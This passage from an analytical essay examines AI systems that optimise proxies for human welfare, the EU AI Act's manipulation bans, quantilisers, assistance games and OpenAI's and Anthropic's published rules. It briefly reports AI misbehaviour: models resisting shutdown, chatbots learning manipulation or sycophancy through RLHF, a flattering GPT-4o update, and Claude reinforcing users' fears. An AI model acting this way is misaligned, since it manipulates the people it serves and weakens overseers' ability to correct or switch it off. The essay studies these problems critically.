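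A tutor who raises a child's ambition can't rely on consent in the same way, because the child's values are still forming. The method therefore matters more. The tutor could show her what engineers do, let her build something and tell her honestly how good it is. Or the tutor could ration its praise so that she came to feel worthless whenever she wasn't working. Both methods might produce the same ambition, and even the same welfare, but only the first leaves her better able to examine the ambition later and reject it.

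The argument from respect applies least to a companion program that keeps its user content. If a man knows what the program is for and enjoys an hour of cheerful conversation every evening, respecting him means leaving him to it. The objection that he is wasting his life is about his welfare. Respect becomes an issue if the program hides things from him to keep him content, such as by steering him away from any mention of a friend, or if it acts hurt when he tries to log off.

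### Parents and doctors

Parents and doctors also try to improve other people's lives, and sometimes they act paternalistically, overriding or steering someone's choices for that person's own good. Their good intentions don't excuse every method. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give an example of manipulation that benefits a patient. His doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses a drug he needs. He isn't convinced but takes it to keep on good terms with her.

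A doctor normally needs an adult patient's consent, and the patient may refuse a treatment that would help. Doctors can act without consent when a patient is unconscious, because there is no decision to override. Parents have more authority because young children can't yet judge what is good for them, but it shrinks as the children grow up. A mother may hide sweets from her four-year-old, but not cigarettes from her thirty-year-old. Patricia Greenspan holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which helps explain the difference. A new AI product has no settled terms, so its users may not know what kind of influence to expect.

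People can respect each other and still intervene in each other's lives. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and contrasts it with the opposite fault of failing to stop someone from doing something very dangerous, such as driving home drunk. Good parents and doctors avoid both faults, and their aims are limited. A doctor who has treated a patient's broken wrist doesn't then try to change his marriage, even if she is sure that would make him happier, whereas a maximiser would have reason to try.

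### The EU's prohibitions

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans two practices that correspond to these concerns, harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The table lists each ban's conditions, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A practice is illegal only if it meets every condition in its column.

| Condition | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
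|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | Subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Influence | The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made | The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of the vulnerable person or of someone in the vulnerable group |
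| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One example of exploitation in *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, is an AI toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

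The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give a reason for the bans that closely resembles Kant's. The bans aim to prevent AI systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". The guidelines, which are not binding, say that manipulation can be banned even if nobody intended it. A system might learn to manipulate because manipulative replies score well in reinforcement learning from human feedback. One example is a well-being chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits. The ban applies, whatever the provider intended, if the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them into exercising without rest or water, and they are likely to suffer harm as serious as a heart attack.

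The legal definition of manipulation includes not only hidden influence but also techniques that people notice but can't resist, according to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble. The recital says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent, and that lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Under both bans, the distortion has to go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

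The law requires significant harm, whereas the argument from respect does not. An app that secretly steered a smoker to quit would probably be legal under these two bans, since he would end up healthier. So would the lie to the lonely man, unless it was likely to seriously harm him or someone else. A companion program that merely kept its user content would also fall outside the bans, but the guidelines suggest that one which made people emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could fall within them. The Commission says that the bans need to be interpreted narrowly because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedom and carries the highest fines. The size of the fines is a sensible reason for the law to tolerate some conduct that is still disrespectful.

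A newer ban gives consent a larger role. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Whether an intimate image of an adult is lawful can depend on whether the person shown freely and explicitly agreed to it, and a regulator doesn't have to show significant harm in each case. The amendment left the bans on manipulation and exploitation in force.

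### What people want from AI

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries described, in their own words, the way an AI model should behave, and coded each answer for the values it mentioned. Although people were not asked about influence, 265 of them (18%) opposed an AI influencing users, which made it the most often rejected trait. Another 12 favoured it and 5 had mixed views. Some wanted the AI to leave decisions to the human, which is close to the argument from respect.

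The figure is hard to interpret because the category also included complaints about biased AI, and someone who wants a neutral chatbot may not be thinking about autonomy. Two people independently coded a sample of the answers and agreed only moderately. The 82% who did not object may also have had no view, since the answers averaged 40 words and nobody had raised the subject. All participants were English-speaking online workers.

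The question also did not distinguish between influence that serves a company and influence that serves the user. Some participants wanted the second kind. One asked that an AI encourage users in severe psychological distress to seek help. This is an attempt to change what users do, but it is open and they can refuse it.

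## Alternatives to maximising a measure of a person

A system can try to help someone without maximising a measure of that person. Its designers can limit how hard it searches for ways to raise the measure, replace the measure, or give the system an aim that doesn't depend on scoring the person's life. All of these still fail if no one has the knowledge of the person that they require.

### Stopping when things get worse

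One remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to build the best proxy available, let the system raise it, and stop as soon as the person's life starts getting worse. The designers then look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether the person's life is improving or declining, not how well it is going.

This method may never find the best life open to the person, and it may not help at all, because even the first step can do harm. It also depends on noticing harm quickly. For example, if a month passes between stages for the woman whose app raised her mood and then weakened her friendships, her life is worth 6 at the start, then 6.58, 6, 5.17 and 4.25. If she notices the first decline at once, she deletes the app after two months, no worse off than when she began. If she takes another two months to notice, her life is worth 4.25 by the time she deletes it,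 and deleting it may not bring her friends back.

She also has to work out what caused the decline. Neth notes that unrelated events can make things worse even while the optimisation is doing good. Her mood might fall in a month when her father is ill, even though the app is helping. The app could pause for randomly chosen weeks so that she could compare weeks with and without it. This would reveal effects that come and go within days, but not slow ones such as gradually losing a friend.

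Her judgement may also change over time, as seems to have happened to John and Shelley with their step counts. An outsider, such as the relative who travelled with them, can spot a decline that the person no longer sees, but can also mistake a change of taste for a decline.

Someone must also be able to stop the system. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. With a commercial app, the obstacle is probably simpler, because the company loses a subscriber. Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping before any harm appears. Their rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and nobody knows that limit for a person's welfare.

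### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser limits the search from the start. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the design with the example of a program whose only task is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser with this task has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a list of ordinary actions and how often each one occurs. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often they ordinarily occur. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as usual, so

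expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

If an ordinary action does 0.01 units of harm on average and q = 0.1, the quantiliser's action does at most 0.1 units on average. The limit applies to every kind of harm, including unforeseen kinds, as long as harm never counts as negative. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score, if all that is known about the harm is its ordinary level.

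The choice of q matters a lot for the chatbot with three possible answers. Answer A is good, B is mediocre, and C is bad but has the highest reward. The chatbot ordinarily gives C 2% of the time.

| q | How often the quantiliser gives C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection removes the mediocre answers and keeps C rare, while a maximiser would always give C. But to choose q well, the designers need a rough idea of how common answers like C are.

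The guarantee also depends on what counts as ordinary. Suppose 10% of ordinary replies flatter the user, and users rate these highest. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then produces only flattering replies. This is within the guarantee, since flattery has become ten times as common, but it doesn't help the user. Quantilisers are therefore better at preventing rare disasters than common faults.

Harm can also build up over many decisions. HeartSteps makes five a day, so with the figures above the daily limit would be 0.5, compared with an ordinary level of 0.05. The danger is greater when the harm comes from a particular sequence of messages. If it takes three unusual messages in a row to talk someone out of a friendship, a quantiliser that picks each message separately could make that sequence 1,000 times as likely. Designers could restore the original limit by ranking whole plans instead of single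 messages, but they would then need to know what an ordinary plan for months of contact with a person looks like.

### Several measures

Another approach is to require good results on several measures. A cautious version judges each option by its worst score, so that success on one measure can't make up for failure on another. If the woman's app tracked friendship as well as mood, and maximised the lower of the two, it would take her to about (3.32, 3.32), the best life she could have.

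This works so well only because she values the two equally and the app measures both perfectly. Suppose her sleep matters just as much and draws on the same budget, but the app doesn't record it. The app then reduces her sleep to zero and keeps mood and friendship at about 3.25 each. Her life is worth 6.5, but an even split between all three would have made it worth 8.2.

In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested a similar idea on language models, scoring each answer with several reward models and using the lowest score. This almost eliminated overoptimisation when the system picked the best of many answers, and reduced it when they trained the system by reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that combining reward models reduces overoptimisation but does not eliminate it, because the models can share an error. If most raters like flattery, every reward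 model trained on their ratings will probably score it too highly.

Neth makes the same point about features that nobody can measure. Even a long list of targets leaves gaps. English hospitals had about 50 kinds of target, but none covered the follow-up appointments that eye patients lost.

A designer can also change the measure over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, assuming Compactness, that optimisation reaches the best feasible state if the proxy always consists of the attributes where extra resources do the most good and the least good, while the others stay fixed. At (4, 2), for example, putting a little more into friendship does the woman four times as much good as putting the same amount into mood, so the app should move some resources back to friendship. But this requires knowing how much each attribute contributes to her life, and Neth objects that people use proxies precisely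 because they don't know this.

Rotating measures is a more modest way to reduce gaming. A school could assess either reading or class discussion each year without announcing which, so teachers would have less reason to neglect either. This would work less well in a fitness app, because users would never know what they were aiming for.

### Later judgements

A developer can also delay asking people for feedback. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to give advice, such as which product to buy, and collected each rating only after simulating what would happen if the user followed the advice. In a study with real people, these chatbots helped users reach their goals more often and left them more satisfied than chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

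Shopping is a favourable case because a buyer soon learns whether a television has the features the chatbot promised. It is much harder to simulate what will happen if the lonely man writes to his friend. The developer could ask the man in six months, but by then he may have stopped using the chatbot, or made up with his friend for some other reason. And if the chatbot kept telling him he was right during those six months, his later judgement would be no more independent than his first.

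### Counting the burden of prompts

The HeartSteps app is a practical example of adding a neglected downside to a measure. In 2019 Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported a six-week trial of its first version with 44 adults. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion, so the researchers could compare the half-hour after a suggestion with the half-hour after one was withheld.

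On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253, a 14% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the study, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps, but the effect shrank over the weeks.

The users may have grown tired of the prompts or just used to them. To allow for this, Liao and colleagues gave the second version's algorithm a "dosage" score based on recent prompts.

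Suppose a prompt adds 100 steps for someone who has had no recent prompts, and 4 fewer steps for each point of that person's dosage score. Under the HeartSteps formula, the score settles at about 4 times the number of prompts sent per day.

| Prompts per day | Dosage | Steps added per prompt | Steps added per day | Daily total minus 30 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 84 | 84 | 54 |
| 2 | 8 | 68 | 136 | 76 |
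| 3 | 12 | 52 | 156 | 66 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 144 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 100 | −50 |

An algorithm that optimises only the next half hour sends all five prompts, because each still adds 20 steps. One that also accounts for the prompts' later negative effects sends three, and the user walks 56 more steps a day.

The last column includes the user's annoyance at each prompt, which the real algorithm leaves out. If avoiding a prompt is worth 30 steps to her, two prompts a day are best. The designers can't work out that figure of 30 from step counts, so they would have to ask her, which would interrupt her again.

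The 2019 trial tested the prompts, not this algorithm. It measured steps over half an hour, which doesn't show whether anyone's health improved.

### Uncertainty about what a person wants

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the idea of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The machine treats what the person says and does as evidence of those preferences, and it has a reason to accept correction because it might be wrong about them. It still maximises a quantity, but it is uncertain what that quantity is.

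Suppose an assistant could write to the lonely man's friend on his behalf. It estimates a 70% chance that the man would welcome this, worth 10 points to him, and a 30% chance that he would hate it, worth −10. It can send the letter straight away or show him the draft first and let him decide.

| What the assistant does | He always judges correctly | He is wrong 20% of the time | He is wrong 40% of the time |
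|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the letter | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows him the draft first | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Asking is better as long as he makes the wrong decision less than 30% of the time. The main attraction of the approach is that the assistant asks because it is uncertain, without anyone having to program it to ask.

But the reason to ask disappears as the assistant becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure he would welcome the letter, sending it without asking is worth 9.8 points, while asking is worth 9.4 if he makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. An assistant that had known him for years would therefore stop asking him about his own friendships. If the decision to send the letter is his, his right to make it shouldn't depend on how hard he is to predict.

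Neth notes that a system may not allow itself to be switched off even when it is uncertain about what a person wants. It may place no value on finding out, or it may not expect the person's response to reveal the answer. He also doubts that learning someone's preferences avoids the need for a proxy, because under standard assumptions this means learning their utility function, which is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

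Assistance games usually assume that the person's preferences stay the same. If the assistant can change them, it might make the person more agreeable before showing them a draft. Designers could cap how far the assistant may shift those preferences, but they would then need to measure the shift.

### Keeping a person's options open

A system could instead help people without working out what they want, by increasing what they are able to do. Researchers call one measure of this empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next:

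empowerment = max I(actions; later states)

Here I is mutual information, measured in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Someone who can bring about four outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can bring about eight has 3.

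This has worked in narrow tasks. In 2025 Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to complete only the parts of a program that were easy to predict and leave the real decisions to the programmer. In a test, 18 people used the assistant and preferred it to the comparison assistant 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. A programmer's goals change from one project to the next, so it helps that the assistant doesn't have to guess them.

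The options in a person's life are harder to count. Suppose a lonely man has four ways to spend a Sunday, which gives him 2 bits of empowerment. Getting his friend back would add a fifth, for about 2.3 bits. A television package with twelve channels would instead give him sixteen options, or 4 bits, so a system that maximised his empowerment would buy the package.

The designers could count all television as one outcome, but then they would be deciding which differences matter to him, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Measured empowerment is therefore a proxy for the freedom that people value, and a strong optimiser can raise it by adding trivial options. Sen and Nussbaum's capabilities avoid this mistake because they concern things people have reason to value, but someone has to choose which capabilities to include.

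Having more options does not always make a person better off. A man who promises to visit his friend every Sunday has fewer ways to spend his Sundays, but he may have a better life. Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. In 2025, Claire Yang and colleagues showed in simulations that an assistant that increased one person's empowerment could reduce a bystander's.

### Norms for a role

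*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, argues that AI systems should not aim at people's preferences, because people construct these from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and may have no settled way to compare very different goods. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system could agree to.

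A tutor's role includes telling a pupil honestly how good her work is, even when she would rather hear praise. The role also limits what the tutor should try to change. An AI tutor might notice that its pupil would be happier with different friends, but choosing her friends isn't its job. The tutor can follow these norms without a numerical measure of how well her life is going, so it doesn't need her to have an exact true objective.

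This approach fits the objections to treating a person as a quantity better than empowerment or assistance games do, because a role can include honesty and consent regardless of their effect on a score. But some roles have bad norms, as when people expected a secretary to cover up her employer's affairs, and new roles, such as AI companion, have hardly any settled norms. A general-purpose chatbot may also be a tutor, a counsellor and a typist within one conversation. The lonely man might want a typist for his letter when a counsellor would first ask whether he should send it.

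Goodhart's law can also apply during training. If a developer uses a second model to grade how well the chatbot's replies fit the role, the grade is a proxy, and the chatbot may learn to sound like a good counsellor without being one.

Roles also change as people spend more time with a system. In 2025 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argued that lasting relationships with AI systems call for "socioaffective alignment". They were concerned that a person's preferences develop within the relationship, so a system can't treat them as formed independently of it. They asked how such a system should balance what a person wants now against what will be good for them later, how it can influence them without taking away their independence, and how it should affect their relationships with other people.

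Evidence on these questions is still limited. In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

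### Developers' stated rules

Two large AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published rules that combine several of these approaches. OpenAI published a short statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, in August 2025. Its longer Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and conduct the company wants its assistant to have.

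| Subject | OpenAI, August 2025 | Model Spec, October 2026 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Measure long-term usefulness, not only whether the user liked the answer | Don't optimise for immediate approval | Avoid sycophancy |
| Use and reliance | Less time in the product is often a good sign, and so are return visits | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |
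| Personal decisions | Help the user think, without deciding for them | Support the user's reflection, without treating a predicted choice as one already made | Respect choices within the user's own life, but voice concerns |

In the 2025 statement, OpenAI says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a form of engagement, and someone who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot also returns every day.

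OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example in the statement has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A user who wants to leave because the session didn't help has no button to press, so a company that used those clicks to measure how useful its product was would overestimate it.

OpenAI's new Model Spec rests on five values, including human agency, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Models may take a particular perspective if a user asks for it, but should not assume the user wants one just because they might like to hear it. This rules out a common kind of sycophancy, in which a chatbot guesses someone's politics and agrees with them.

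In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes a model can make, either chasing immediate approval or privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. OpenAI says the model may point out what the person is overlooking, for instance that they might regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to them. Under this rule, the assistant that was 99% sure about the lonely man's letter would still have to ask him. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

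Some of these protections are defaults. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), allowed users and developers to override many defaults, but not the ban on using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. If this also applies to the new defaults on human agency, a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models may have some freedom to weaken them.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. It compares Claude to a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. This comparison resembles a norm for a role. Anthropic asks Claude to draw on what people have long recognised about good and bad company rather than supplying a theory of welfare. For example, people have long recognised that flattery and isolation do damage and that moralising is disrespectful. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude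 can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

How much reliance is too much depends on the person. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, while a student may have said that she wants to improve. Whether she would endorse her reliance on reflection is a sensible test, though it becomes less reliable if months of conversation have changed how she reflects. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off". This is harmless as a description of a good friend, but as a training target it would reward the chatbot that told the lonely man he had done nothing wrong.

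### Whether models follow the rules

These documents describe what the companies intend. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Newsroom America reports that it said the same about the new version. Anthropic warns in its introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and refers readers to its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, for the differences. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing such rules and lists eight open problems.

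A written rule can have little effect if nobody tests whether models follow it. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It has since added emotional reliance on AI to the standard safety tests for its new models. A test is stronger evidence of commitment than a stated aim, because a model can fail it. But if OpenAI also trained its models until they passed, the test would become a target, and a pass would be weaker evidence of how users were doing.

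The best evidence from ordinary use of Claude is Sharma and colleagues' study. In rare cases, Claude reinforced users' fears of persecution, which goes against Anthropic's rule on sycophancy. The conversations took place in December 2025, before the January version of the constitution, so they don't show whether that version made a difference.

A randomised trial could show more. A company could give some users a model trained on the rules about well-being and reliance and others a model trained without them, and have outside researchers follow both groups for a year. The researchers would need to ask about things the chatbot was not trained to improve, such as whether users had kept in touch with their friends. They should also question some users only after a few weeks away from the chatbot, when it would have less influence on their answers.
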